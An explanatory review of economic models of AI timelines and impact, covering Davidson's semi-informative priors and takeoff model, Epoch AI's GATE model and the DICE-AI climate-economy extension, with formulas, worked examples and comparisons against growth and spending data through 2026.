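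The first of these removes the infinity but still allows enormous growth, with AI as the cause Roodman considers most plausible. The third can turn growth into decline. When Roodman added natural resources to a simulated economy, it took off about a thousand years earlier, but then used up the resources and output collapsed.

He concludes that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory suggests, and that it could spike or plunge. That is a much weaker claim than a date of 2047, and the evidence supports it better. But it helps little in predicting when AI will arrive, because the model has no variable for AI.

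### Each year as a trial

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) directly forecast the arrival of AGI that costs no more than a person doing the same task. He asked what someone should believe about when AGI would arrive if they had gone into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference, and had since heard only how much research was going on and that AGI did not yet exist.

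Davidson treats each year of research as a trial that succeeds with an unknown probability *p*. Before the first trial, the forecaster assigns a probability distribution to *p*. Davidson usually uses the density (N − 1)(1 − p)^(N−2), whose mean is 1/*N*. This mean is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year.

For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaging this over the density gives:

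chance of *n* failures = (N − 1) / (N − 1 + n)

To get the chance that the next *m* trials also fail, divide the chance of *n* + *m* failures by the chance of *n*. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the updating rule:

chance of success in the next *m* trials = m / (N − 1 + n + m)

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1 in 300. By 2020 there had been 64 failures. The chance of success in the 16 years to 2036 is 16 / (299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2 percent. For the 80 years to 2100 it is 80 / (299 + 64 + 80), or 18 percent.

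*N* − 1 is also the number of years within which the forecaster originally gave success a 50 percent chance. A first-trial probability of 1 in 300 therefore means that in 1956 the forecaster's median date was 299 years away. The 64 failures lower the chance for the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, because decades without success are weak evidence for someone who already expected a long wait.

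| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 20% | 55% |
| 1 in 50 | 12% | 41% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.9% | 33% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 7.0% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 0.5% | 2.5% |

The first row is Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating a probability without any background knowledge. Davidson rejects it because it would have given AGI a 91 percent chance of arriving within ten years of the Dartmouth conference. Some background knowledge is necessary, which is why he calls his priors "semi-informative".

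### Where 1 in 300 comes from

Davidson looked for that knowledge in four reference classes.

| Reference class | Reasoning | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven successes took a median of 75 years | Above 1 in 3,000; cautious estimate 1 in 300, optimistic 1 in 50 |
| Transformative technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | High odds for all of them would imply implausibly many breakthroughs per decade | Below 1 in 100 |
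| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in all of history | Below 1 in 130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians solved about 1 in 170 open ones a year | About 1 in 170 |

Davidson considers the first class the most relevant, but a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, so his cautious estimate allows for the missing failures. The mathematical data are the best of the four but the least relevant. He calls all the arguments fairly weak and says that someone else could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which gives a forecast for 2100 of between 7 and 33 percent.

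The other choices matter less. For example, assuming that AGI requires two separate breakthroughs raises the figure for 2036 from 4.2 to 5.4 percent, if the chance of success within the first hundred years stays the same. The extra requirement makes early success less likely and so moves probability to later years.

A reader commenting on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explanation of the method that Epoch AI published in 2022, objected that a "first trial" of AGI research is meaningless and cannot have a sensible probability. Under the formula, switching from yearly to monthly trials hardly changes the forecast if the original median stays at 299 years, which partly answers the objection. The forecaster therefore needs to choose only that median, though it is debatable whether anyone could have chosen it sensibly in 1956.

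### Counting researchers and computation

Defining a trial as a calendar year doesn't account for how much research happens that year, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. If that total grows exponentially, every year contains the same number of trials, and faster growth means more trials per year.

He treated 4.3 percent a year, the average growth in American research effort since 1930, as normal. For AI he used 11 percent, based on the growth in published papers. Growth of 11 percent produces about 2.5 times as many trials a year as growth of 4.3 percent, so each calendar year counts as 2.5 normal ones. The 64 past years become 159 and the 16 future years become 40. The rule then gives 40 / (299 + 159 + 40), or 8 percent by 2036. The result rises less than 2.5-fold because the past years without success also count for more.

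For computation, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the size of the largest training run. Davidson estimated, mainly from the AlexNet comparison that Cotra also used, that one doubling of researcher-years was equivalent to about five doublings of computation. With a first-trial probability equivalent to 1 in 300 a year, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 7 percent if the largest run then cost $100 million, and 13 percent if it cost $100 billion. His central estimate was 15 percent once he included versions based on biological anchors, some of which start counting trials much later.

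Davidson combined the three methods by giving each a starting weight of 30 percent and reserving 10 percent for AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of the versions that had made AGI before 2020 most likely. His published probability of AGI is 8 percent by 2036 (range 1 to 18 percent) and 20 percent by 2100 (range 5 to 35 percent).

Counting researchers and computation thus doubles the probability of AGI by 2036 but hardly changes the probability by 2100, which was 18 percent with calendar years. The chance Davidson gave to AGI being impossible keeps the 2100 figure down, and slower growth in research later in the century presumably does too. Cotra's model gave almost 80 percent by 2100. The two forecasts differ largely because Davidson deliberately excluded evidence about how close existing systems were to AGI.

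### What the years since 2020 can test

World output shrank by about 3 percent in 2020, rebounded by more than 6 percent in 2021 and then grew by a little over 3 percent a year to 2024. The total increase from 2019 to 2024 was about 15 percent, whereas on Roodman's smooth curve it would have been almost 50 percent.

The model's random term is large enough that this gap could be due to chance. For an economy the size of 2019's, a typical one-year shock is about 10 percent of output. By a rough calculation, the economy would have grown as slowly as it really did in about one in five of the model's possible histories. Shocks that large are unrealistic for modern times, since annual growth stayed between about −1 and 7 percent from 1950 to 2019. Another decade of growth near 3 percent would be much harder to attribute to chance. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed tests that could detect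 an acceleration before it shows up in total output.

Davidson's forecasts of research inputs are easier to check, and the one for computation was far too low. In his central case, the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2036. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and Epoch AI later found that spending was growing 2.5-fold a year, a rate at which a run would cost $1 billion by about 2026. If training computation keeps growing four- to fivefold a year until 2030, it will have grown more in the ten years from 2020 than it does in the sixteen years to 2036 in Davidson's most aggressive case, so the 13 percent chance he gave for 2036 would apply to 2030 instead.

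Growth in researcher-years is harder to measure now that AI agents do some of the research. If their work counts, 11 percent a year is probably much too low as well.

The framework takes into account only whether AGI exists, so its forecast can fall even while AI improves. Davidson calculated that if there was no AGI by 2025, the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8 to 4.6 percent. No system met his definition by then, so the lower figure applies, even though AI had advanced from GPT-3 to gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad. Davidson listed this as a weakness of the method and meant his result as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence. By 2026 that other evidence was much more informative than the base rate.

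Even AGI arriving before 2036 would not prove the method wrong, since events with an 8 percent chance sometimes happen. A better test, suggested by Davidson, is to list the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, apply the same rule to each, and count how many arrived on time.

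## AI and economic growth in one model: Davidson's takeoff model and GATE

Cotra fixed the paths of spending, chip prices and algorithms in advance, so in her model an AI that could design chips would not make them any cheaper. Two later models calculate some of these drivers from each other. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for Open Philanthropy, includes a research feedback loop. *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model by Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, also calculates how much the world should invest.

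| Driver | Cotra, 2020 | Davidson, 2023 | GATE, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips and algorithms | Fixed trends with upper limits | Depend on human and AI research | Depend on research spending |
| Spending on AI | Fixed path | Preset growth rates, plus the effect of a growing economy | A planner chooses it |
| World output | Fixed growth of about 3 percent | Rises as AI automates tasks | Rises as AI automates tasks |
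| Computation needed for full automation | Probability distribution | Nearly the same distribution | One number, which users can change |

### From 20 percent of tasks to all of them

Davidson's model forecasts the arrival of AI that could automate every cognitive task, including the mental part of physical jobs. It weights each task by its economic value in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year and there are enough chips to replace everyone who does it. Takeoff is the time between AI that could automate 20 percent of tasks and AI that could automate all of them. At 20 percent, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, since workers receive roughly half of the $100 trillion total. In 2023, AI could automate less than 1 percent of tasks.

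The model ranks tasks by the effective training compute AI needs to perform them. Davidson's best guess is that 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms is enough for the easiest 20 percent of tasks, and 10³⁶ is enough for all of them. The evidence for this gap of four orders of magnitude is thin. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two jumps of that size might take AI from the easiest 20 percent to all tasks, a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Differences in human brain size and IQ suggested only one or two. He considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

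AI speeds up the crossing by doing research. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative research spending had produced about five doublings in the computation a dollar buys, and 1.25 doublings in algorithmic efficiency. In his model AI adds to the research effort. If it automates a share *x* of research tasks, the work done each year rises by a factor between:

1 / (1 − x) and 1 / (1 − x)³

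Automating half of research speeds it up between two- and eightfold. The twofold figure comes from people moving to the remaining tasks, which doubles the number working on each. The eightfold figure also allows for an unlimited number of AI workers on the automated half, whose extra output partly makes up for the shortage of people. The same formula applies to the whole economy.

Investment in Davidson's model is only partly endogenous. Davidson assumed that the world "wakes up" when AI could automate about 6 percent of tasks. Annual growth in the labour and capital used for chip research then rises from about 4 to 17 percent, and the share of the world's chips used for the largest training run triples every year up to a cap. Davidson called these assumptions "hacky", because nothing in the model gives investors a reason to spend more.

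With Davidson's best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about twelve years if AI does no research and about five if it does. He then ran 10,000 simulations with varying inputs.

| Percentile of simulations | AI could automate all cognitive tasks | Years from 20 to 100 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2029 | 0.8 |
| 20th | 2032 | 1.2 |
| 50th | 2043 | 2.9 |
| 80th | 2070 | 7.6 |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 12.5 |

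The columns are separate distributions, and the last one covers only simulations that reach full automation by 2100. The median date is ten years earlier than Cotra's, mostly because AI speeds up research and raises the output that pays for training runs. Davidson's own median for takeoff was also three years, but he gave a 10 percent chance that it would take more than twenty. He thought companies would need time to deploy AI and move staff, a delay the model ignores.

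A slower takeoff can bring full automation sooner. If the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap means that AI can do the first 20 percent of tasks earlier, so it has longer to help with the research that leads to full automation. With a requirement of 10³⁹ FLOP and a gap of six orders of magnitude, full automation arrives in 2050, twelve years earlier than under Cotra's assumptions.

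Ten years before full automation, world output in the model's median simulation is growing fast enough to double in 21 years. Two years before, the doubling time is 2.4 years, and one year before, it is less than nine months. Davidson considered these growth rates too high because the model assumes instant deployment. Crox later compared Davidson's assumed growth in computation and algorithms with Epoch AI's data and found it much too slow.

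### How GATE turns money into computation

GATE tracks the effective compute that all the world's AI chips can supply in a year. Algorithmic efficiency starts at 1 in 2025 and grows through research:

yearly growth in efficiency = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

*S* is efficiency, *R* is research spending, and θ is set to match the growth observed at the start. The exponent λ is 0.14, so spending ten times as much on research raises the growth rate by only 38 percent. The term with φ makes each improvement harder than the last. Economists call this growth semi-endogenous because it comes from research inside the model, but keeping it steady requires ever more research.

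The same equation governs how much computation a dollar's worth of new chips provides. Growth in each quantity slows as it approaches its ceiling, which by default is 10,000 times the starting level for algorithms and 100,000 times for chips. Better algorithms improve every existing chip at once, but better chip designs help only through newly built and installed chips.

Installing chips quickly is expensive, since factories take about two years to build and depend on scarce equipment. GATE represents this with an adjustment cost. At the default settings, the formula is:

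cost = (V / 8) × ((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1)

*V* is what the existing chips would cost at current prices, and *x* is the ratio of new chips to existing ones. According to Epoch AI's documentation for the model, AI systems could use about 10²⁸ FLOP a year at the start of 2025, and a dollar bought 10¹⁸ FLOP a year. That makes *V* about $10 billion.

| New chips relative to existing stock | Price without adjustment costs | Cost in the model |
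|---|---|---|
| 0.3, enough to replace old chips | $3 billion | $7 billion |
| 1 | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| 2 | $20 billion | $780 billion |
| 5 | $50 billion | $18 trillion |

The starting stock of computation looks far too small, because the same documentation puts spending on AI computing in 2024 at around $200 billion. Epoch AI reached it by cutting outside estimates of the world's computation by a factor of ten or more, to exclude chips that could not easily switch to AI. If the simulation starts from this stock, most of the spending in a multi-trillion-dollar chip programme goes to overcoming bottlenecks rather than to chips.

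### From computation to output

Part of the effective compute goes into one continuous training run, which stands in for the largest real runs. The rest runs trained models. Letting a model reason for longer counts as up to 316 times more training. The share of tasks that AI can do then follows from:

share automated = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log₁₀ E − 30.6) / 5.9

*E* is the size of the training run after that adjustment. Below about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, the share of tasks automated stays at 10 percent, and at 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP it reaches 100 percent. In between, each tenfold increase in *E* automates another 15 percent of tasks. The tasks include physical ones, and GATE does not specify which are automated first.

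AI also uses more computation to perform harder tasks. Matching one human worker for a year takes 10¹⁵ FLOP on the easiest task and 10²⁴ on the hardest. An allocation of 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore provide about 130 billion digital workers for a task a tenth of the way up the scale, 32 million for one halfway up and 1,000 for the hardest.

Production combines the workers on all tasks:

labour = (average of n^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

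output = A × labour^0.65 × capital^0.35

Here *n* is the number of human and digital workers on a task, and ρ is −0.65. A negative ρ makes the tasks imperfect substitutes, so extra work on one cannot fully make up for missing work on another. If some share of tasks had no workers, output would be zero. Productivity *A* stays constant, so AI raises output only by adding workers, not by inventing better drugs or engines.

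A planner who knows the model's whole future divides output each year among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, chip research and algorithm research. The planner also divides computation between training and running AI, and aims to maximise people's welfare from consumption over time. Welfare a year later counts for about 5 percent less, and an extra dollar is worth 37 percent as much to someone who consumes twice as much. The program searches for the best plan over 160 years and reports the first 80, which takes the results just past 2100.

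### One year, step by step

The following example uses GATE's default starting values but an invented budget, closer to real AI spending than to what the planner would choose.

1. World output is $110 trillion. The planner spends $780 billion on chips and doubles research spending, to $200 billion for chips and $10 billion for algorithms. Consumption and ordinary capital get the remaining $109 trillion.
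2. The additional research makes the computation a dollar buys grow by 30 percent instead of 27.5, and algorithmic efficiency by 77 percent instead of 70.
3. New chips add twice the existing stock, while 30 percent of the old stock wears out or becomes obsolete. Physical computation rises from 10²⁸ to 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year. Better algorithms bring effective compute to 4.8 × 10²⁸.
4. A tenth of the year's original 10²⁸ FLOP goes into training. The largest run grows from 5 × 10²⁵ to about 10²⁷ FLOP, which counts as 3 × 10²⁹ once the model can think for longer.
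5. This is still below the point where automation starts to spread, so AI can do the same 10 percent of tasks as before.
6. There are more digital workers on those tasks, but people still do the other 90 percent, so output hardly changes.

If computation grew by similar factors in the second year, the largest run would pass the threshold in the third, and AI could do about 16 percent of tasks. A planner with foresight pays for the first two years to get this later automation, even though an investor who judged the programme by its early returns would cancel it.

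### What GATE predicts by default

The planner's own choices are far more extreme. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, about 24 percent of world output. Epoch AI's launch post for *GATE* (2025) had put it at 20 percent, or nearly $20 trillion. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward by even a few years could justify an enormous investment.

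In the model, world output grows by 23 percent in 2027. Growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, but explosive growth, usually defined as more than 30 percent a year, requires automating 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Even with modest returns to research, the world has enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

These results are projections, not forecasts, and Epoch AI recommends using them only to study the general pattern. Potlogea and Ho call 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The same figure was singled out with astonishment on the podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*.

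Potlogea and Ho tried three optional settings that make the model's projections more conservative. The first reduces the gains from research, since companies cannot capture all the benefits of their discoveries. The second makes the planner unsure whether AI will ever automate more than 30 percent of tasks. The third prevents workers from changing tasks. The first setting hardly affects investment in 2025, and adding the second lowers it only from 24 to 15 percent of output. With all three, the economy still grows by 12 percent a year when 40 percent of tasks are automated, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their twentieth-century peaks.

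GATE leaves out the feedback at the centre of Davidson's model, in which AI speeds up AI research. In GATE's equations, progress in chips and algorithms depends on how much is spent on research, whether people or AI do it, so AI speeds up progress mainly by making the world richer. Davidson expected less than a year between AGI and superintelligence, because AI systems doing research would rapidly improve their own software. In GATE, algorithms could improve that fast only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000 percent a year. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out AI's effect on research in general could make their growth estimates too low.

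### The inputs that matter most

Epoch AI considers the most important settings to be the compute requirement for full automation, the width of the gap and the returns to research. The compute requirement comes from Cotra's biological anchors and ranges from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. The table shows how much the largest training run must grow from its 2025 size under three values of this requirement, with the other settings at their defaults.

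| Requirement for full automation | Growth before automation spreads | Growth before full automation | Tasks automated by each tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 6-fold | 63,000-fold | 22 percent |
| 10³⁶·⁵ (default) | 230-fold | 200 million-fold | 15 percent |
| 10⁴¹ | 24,000-fold | 6 trillion-fold | 11 percent |

The default may be too high even for someone who accepts the anchors. Cotra estimated her requirement for 2020 algorithms, while GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year in between, the same requirement would be about 240 times lower in GATE's units, or roughly 10³⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's explanation of the default does not include this conversion.

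The returns to research are also unclear. Progress can accelerate if the ratio λ/φ stays above 1 but slows if it is below 1. For algorithms, the documentation gives a ratio of 1.25. *GATE* gives φ as 0.32, so the ratio is 0.44 when λ is 0.14. The paper's φ is apparently based on the effect of additional researchers, which is larger than the effect of additional money. Readers who rebuild the model from the paper could therefore get slower progress than those who follow the documentation.

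For the later part of the century, GATE's settings matter less than its design. If most tasks are automated within two decades, more than half of the period to 2100 comes after that. Epoch AI warns that GATE is likely to predict poorly from about the point of full automation. For example, its planner then stops training new AI models, because GATE includes no tasks beyond those that people can do. GATE can produce a curve that runs to 2100, but Epoch AI designed it for the transition to full automation.

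### GATE's first two years and the real ones

Actual spending on AI has grown quickly but is still far below what the planner would spend. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it for AI. Epoch AI estimated spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at $1 trillion a year, which is just under 1 percent of world output and about one twenty-fifth of the optimal amount for 2025. World output grew by a little over 3 percent in 2025, and forecasters at the start of 2026 expected about the same growth that year.

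The comparison shows that GATE's default run does not describe how investors behave. It does not show that they are right to spend less, because GATE assumes a planner who knows that full automation is possible and what it will cost. The planner also counts benefits to everyone, including those a company could not charge for, and can redirect a quarter of the world's output immediately. These differences made a large first-year gap between modelled and actual investment almost certain.

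Potlogea and Ho say they cannot fully explain the gap. They take it as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI, but it could equally mean that investors know about obstacles the model omits, such as the cost of robots for physical work. The second explanation seems likelier for most of the gap. If underinvestment were leaving trillions of dollars in profits unclaimed, somebody should invest more to claim them, even if no company could capture all the gains. More investment would not necessarily be better for society, either. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, points out that companies also ignore the harm their AI might do to others, such as greater biological risks or political instability.

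GATE's growth figures depend on its investment figures. Growth of 23 percent in 2027, for example, depends on spending $25 trillion in 2025. Without that spending, ordinary growth in 2027 would not show that GATE is wrong about what the spending could achieve.

A fairer test applies GATE's automation rule to the actual amount of computation. By default, automation starts to spread when the largest training run reaches about 10²⁸ FLOP, measured with 2025 algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year for two years, a real run of 10²⁶ FLOP would count as about 10²⁷. At that level GATE too would predict almost no additional growth from AI, so the slow growth of 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence about this part of the model. If training runs pass 10²⁸ by a wide margin and AI still takes over no additional work, the default rule will be wrong.

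The rule already has a problem in the other direction, because it keeps the automated share at exactly 10 percent until the threshold, while the documentation cites research suggesting that current systems can do tasks that older ones could not. Sarma and colleagues call for independent researchers to compare influential models like this with outcomes as evidence accumulates. For GATE, the share of tasks automated would be a more useful measure than world output, which will change late.

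### Do the hardest tasks hold back growth?

Many economists doubt that AI could cause such growth, because some tasks will remain hard to automate. Suppose AI could design a house, order the materials and get the permits in a minute, but people still had to install the pipes. Houses would get cheaper, but the number built would soon depend on the number of plumbers. Plumbing would also make up a growing share of the cost. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who used it to explain why services such as live music become relatively more expensive as manufacturing gets more productive. Daron Acemoglu, a prominent sceptic, expects AI to add less than 2 percent to American output over ten years.

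Davidson and the GATE team both include bottlenecks in their models but argue that the effect is weaker than it sounds. People whose tasks are automated can move to the remaining tasks, for example by becoming plumbers, so the same workforce concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks as automation continues. The table shows how much output would rise, compared with output at 10 percent automation, if digital workers were unlimited and ordinary capital stayed the same. It uses GATE's production equations with two values of ρ, the default and the lowest the model allows.

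| Tasks automated | Default ρ, workers move freely | Default ρ, workers cannot move | ρ = −5, workers move freely | ρ = −5, workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.03 times |
| 50% | 2.6 times | 1.8 times | 1.6 times | 1.1 times |
| 70% | 6.1 times | 3 times | 2.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 38 times | 9 times | 5.6 times | 1.3 times |

Unautomated tasks limit output at every stage, but in the default column the limit rises steeply. Growth therefore depends on how fast automation spreads. Under the default assumptions, the growth it causes is approximately:

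growth = 1.65 × yearly increase in the automated share / share not yet automated

When 30 percent of tasks are automated, growth of 20 percent a year requires AI to take over another 8.5 percent of all tasks annually. Under GATE's automation rule, that requires effective training compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, much less than the roughly 12-fold annual growth Epoch AI has measured. This explains why Potlogea and Ho found rapid growth so easy to produce.

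It also shows where a sceptic could disagree. At the same pace of automation, growth falls to about 12 percent a year if workers cannot change tasks, and to about 9 percent if they can but ρ is −5. With both restrictions, it is under 2 percent. Potlogea and Ho found that growth usually stays rapid with much stronger bottlenecks between tasks, and that it also does so when their three cautious settings are combined. Their results do not cover the last column of the table, where tasks are very poor substitutes and workers cannot change tasks. That combination is too pessimistic for several decades, since people retrain and new workers choose different careers, but it may be roughly right for the first few years.

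Nobody knows the right value of ρ for an economy with advanced AI. Epoch AI based the default on studies of how easily machines have replaced labour, but ρ measures how easily one task can replace another. Golub also objects to treating ρ as constant, because AI that now assists experienced professionals might later replace or supervise them. He adds that automation may create new tasks, such as taking part in trials of drugs that AI has developed. If people kept finding new work that only they could do, the automated share of tasks might never approach 100 percent.

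Physical work is the most serious bottleneck for GATE, because the model assumes that computation alone can replace a person at any task. In practice, replacing the world's manual workers would also require hundreds of millions of robots. Davidson avoided part of this problem by limiting AI to cognitive tasks and leaving others to machines and equipment. In his model, automating all cognitive work with an unlimited supply of AI, but no additional equipment, would raise world output about sixfold. This increase would happen only once, and further growth would depend on how quickly factories could produce more equipment.

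## AI in a climate-economy model: DICE-AI, 2026

GATE does not model the climate, so growth in it causes no environmental damage. Climate researchers routinely run models to 2100, but until recently AI played almost no part in them. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added an AI sector to DICE, a small and widely used model of the world economy and climate. Their version, DICE-AI, projects how AI could affect growth, emissions and temperature over the century.

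### Storylines turned into numbers

Future emissions depend on how many people there are, how much they produce and where their energy comes from. Nobody can predict these for 2100, so climate researchers start from written storylines called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). *The roads ahead* (O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues, 2015) sets out five. The table draws on summaries from *Digital transformation in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Fan, Wilson and colleagues) and the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes.

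| Storyline | Economic growth | Technological development | Difficulty of cutting emissions | Difficulty of adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, sustainability | High in poorer countries, medium in rich ones | Rapid | Low | Low |
| SSP2, middle of the road | Medium, uneven | Medium, uneven | Medium | Medium |
| SSP3, regional rivalry | Slow | Slow | High | High |
| SSP4, inequality | Low in poor countries, medium elsewhere | Rapid in high-tech economies, slow elsewhere | Low | High |
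| SSP5, fossil-fuelled development | High | Rapid | High | Low |

Specialists then estimate population, output and urbanisation for each storyline. An integrated assessment model, which combines systems such as the economy, energy and climate, turns those estimates and an assumed climate policy into yearly emissions. Climate models then calculate the resulting warming.

SSP2, for example, now has 9.9 billion people in 2100. If governments keep their 2025 climate policies, SSP2 leads to annual emissions of 34 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (GtCO2) and 2.9°C of warming by 2100, according to Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*. With much stricter policies, warming in 2100 is 1.7 or 1.8°C under the same storyline. The developers attach no probabilities to these scenarios, and they warn against treating the 2.9°C case as the most likely one.

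### Where AI was missing

The storylines describe technology only in general terms, and mostly in relation to energy. Fan and colleagues found that the storylines do not explicitly mention digitalisation, apart from a passing reference in SSP5. When researchers updated the projections in 2024, they lowered projected income per person in 2100 by 10 to 25 percent in most of the storylines, so they evidently did not expect AI to make the world much richer.

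That omission could matter a great deal. *How will artificial intelligence influence climate science?* (Rylander, 2024) describes a commentary in which Henrik Carlsen and three colleagues argue that AI could change every driver in the SSPs. Carlsen thought researchers might respond by giving up on long-range social scenarios, assembling more flexible ones from a database of factors, or using AI to help write them.

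Most climate-economy modelling has so far covered AI's effects one part at a time. Fan, Wilson and colleagues project in *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways* that data centres will use between 1,800 and 5,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2050. This range depends more on how data centres develop than on the choice of socioeconomic pathway. A 2026 preprint, *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures*, puts total carbon dioxide emissions up to 2040 between 1.4 percent below and 11 percent above a baseline without AI.

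Fan and colleagues use the economic growth in the storylines to project digitalisation. Countries therefore become more digital as they grow richer, but the projections leave out any effect of digitalisation on growth. To include that effect, a modeller has to change the growth path.

### An AI sector inside DICE

William Nordhaus published the first version of DICE in 1992. Output depends on capital, labour and productivity, as it does in International Futures, but the modeller sets the paths of productivity and population in advance (Cai, 2025, *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*). Production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces output. In the 2023 version, the loss is 3.1 percent of output at 3°C of warming and 7 percent at 4.5°C. As in GATE, a planner divides output, here among consumption, investment and emission cuts.

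Ye and colleagues gave AI its own production equation:

AI output = A_AI × AI capital^0.34 × AI labour^0.66

The sector starts in 2020 with $0.95 trillion of capital and always employs 0.3 percent of the workforce. The planner decides how much to invest. In 2020 the world invested about $0.42 trillion in the sector, or 0.31 percent of output. If investment stays at that share, the model reproduces the growth path of the original DICE. Any AI output beyond what that share produces raises growth in two ways.

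The first is through productivity, *A*:

yearly growth in A = preset growth + θ × extra AI output × A^(−β)

The positive number θ sets the strength of the effect. Because β is also positive, a given amount of AI adds less to growth as the economy becomes more productive, which represents ideas getting harder to find.

The second is automation, which raises the exponent on capital from its usual 0.3 towards 0.34 or 0.40, depending on the scenario, and lowers the exponent on labour. An economy with many machines per worker then produces more.

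AI also affects emissions. A dollar of AI capital emits more than a dollar of ordinary capital because data centres use so much electricity. Ye and colleagues put the AI sector's emissions at 220 million tonnes in 2020, including those from making the equipment. The economic growth that AI brings also adds ordinary factories and machines, which increase emissions further. But AI helps the rest of the economy cut its emissions by up to 10 percent at no extra cost.

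Finally, AI helps people adapt to a warmer climate, for instance through better flood warnings. Ye and colleagues multiply the usual climate damage by:

0.58 + 0.42 × (0.95 / AI capital)^0.17

In the run Ye and colleagues used to set this formula, AI capital reaches $51.5 trillion by 2050. The formula then gives 0.79, which means that AI prevents about a fifth of the damage. Even unlimited AI capital would prevent only 42 percent, because they assume that AI can at best halve the losses in areas such as farming and health and cannot reduce them in others, such as tourism.

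### Two growth rates and their origins

In the original DICE, income per person grows by 1.8 percent a year in 2100. Ye and colleagues created two alternatives. In one, AI resembles past information and communication technology (ICT), and growth settles at about 2.1 percent. In the other, AI resembles an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1 percent.

For its ICT-like scenario, DICE-AI reviews published estimates of AI's effect on productivity, which range from Acemoglu's 0.53 percent in total over a decade to almost 2 percentage points every year. It assumes a gain of 0.265 percent by 2030, half of Acemoglu's figure, because the model counts automation's contribution separately. Before climate damage, income per person is about 4 percent above the original DICE path by mid-century and 14 percent above it by 2100.

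No comparable estimates exist for an industrial revolution, so Ye and colleagues turned to history.

| Industrial revolution | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: productivity in England | About 0.2% | About 0.5% | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Second: world income per person | 0.54% | 1.20% | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Third, digital: world income per person | 1.20% | 2.50% | 2.1 | 1.3 |

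The average ratio is about 2.3, and multiplying DICE's 1.8 percent by 2.3 gives 4.1 percent. But nobody knows whether a technological revolution multiplies the growth rate or adds to it. Adding the historical differences to 1.8 percent would give only 2.1 to 3.1 percent, and the bottom of that range equals the growth rate in the ICT-like scenario.

The third revolution, the spread of digital technology after 1970, is an odd precedent because much the same technology supports both the modest scenario and the revolutionary one. The 1.20 percent "before" figure also matches the rate for 1870–1914, which suggests that the comparison skips the post-war boom. In Roodman's data, world output grew faster in the 1950s than in the 1990s. The digital revolution would probably show no acceleration if it were compared with the decades just before 1970.

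Nor is 4.1 percent an upper bound on what other economists have modelled, since growth in GATE's default run is several times faster.

### Emissions and warming

The main results assume little effort to cut emissions. The average carbon price starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5 percent a year, reaching about $43 in 2100.

| Result with low abatement | Original DICE | ICT-like AI | Revolution-like AI |
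|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person, 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Annual emissions, 2100 | 61.8 GtCO2 | 76.2 GtCO2 | 111.1 GtCO2 |
| Warming by 2100 | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Share of AI's benefits lost to climate costs | Not applicable | 21% | 27% |

In the ICT-like scenario, the larger economy adds 12.8 GtCO2 a year by 2100 and the AI sector adds 9.9. In the revolution scenario, the larger economy adds 21.2 and the AI sector adds 40.4, roughly what the world emits from fossil fuels today.

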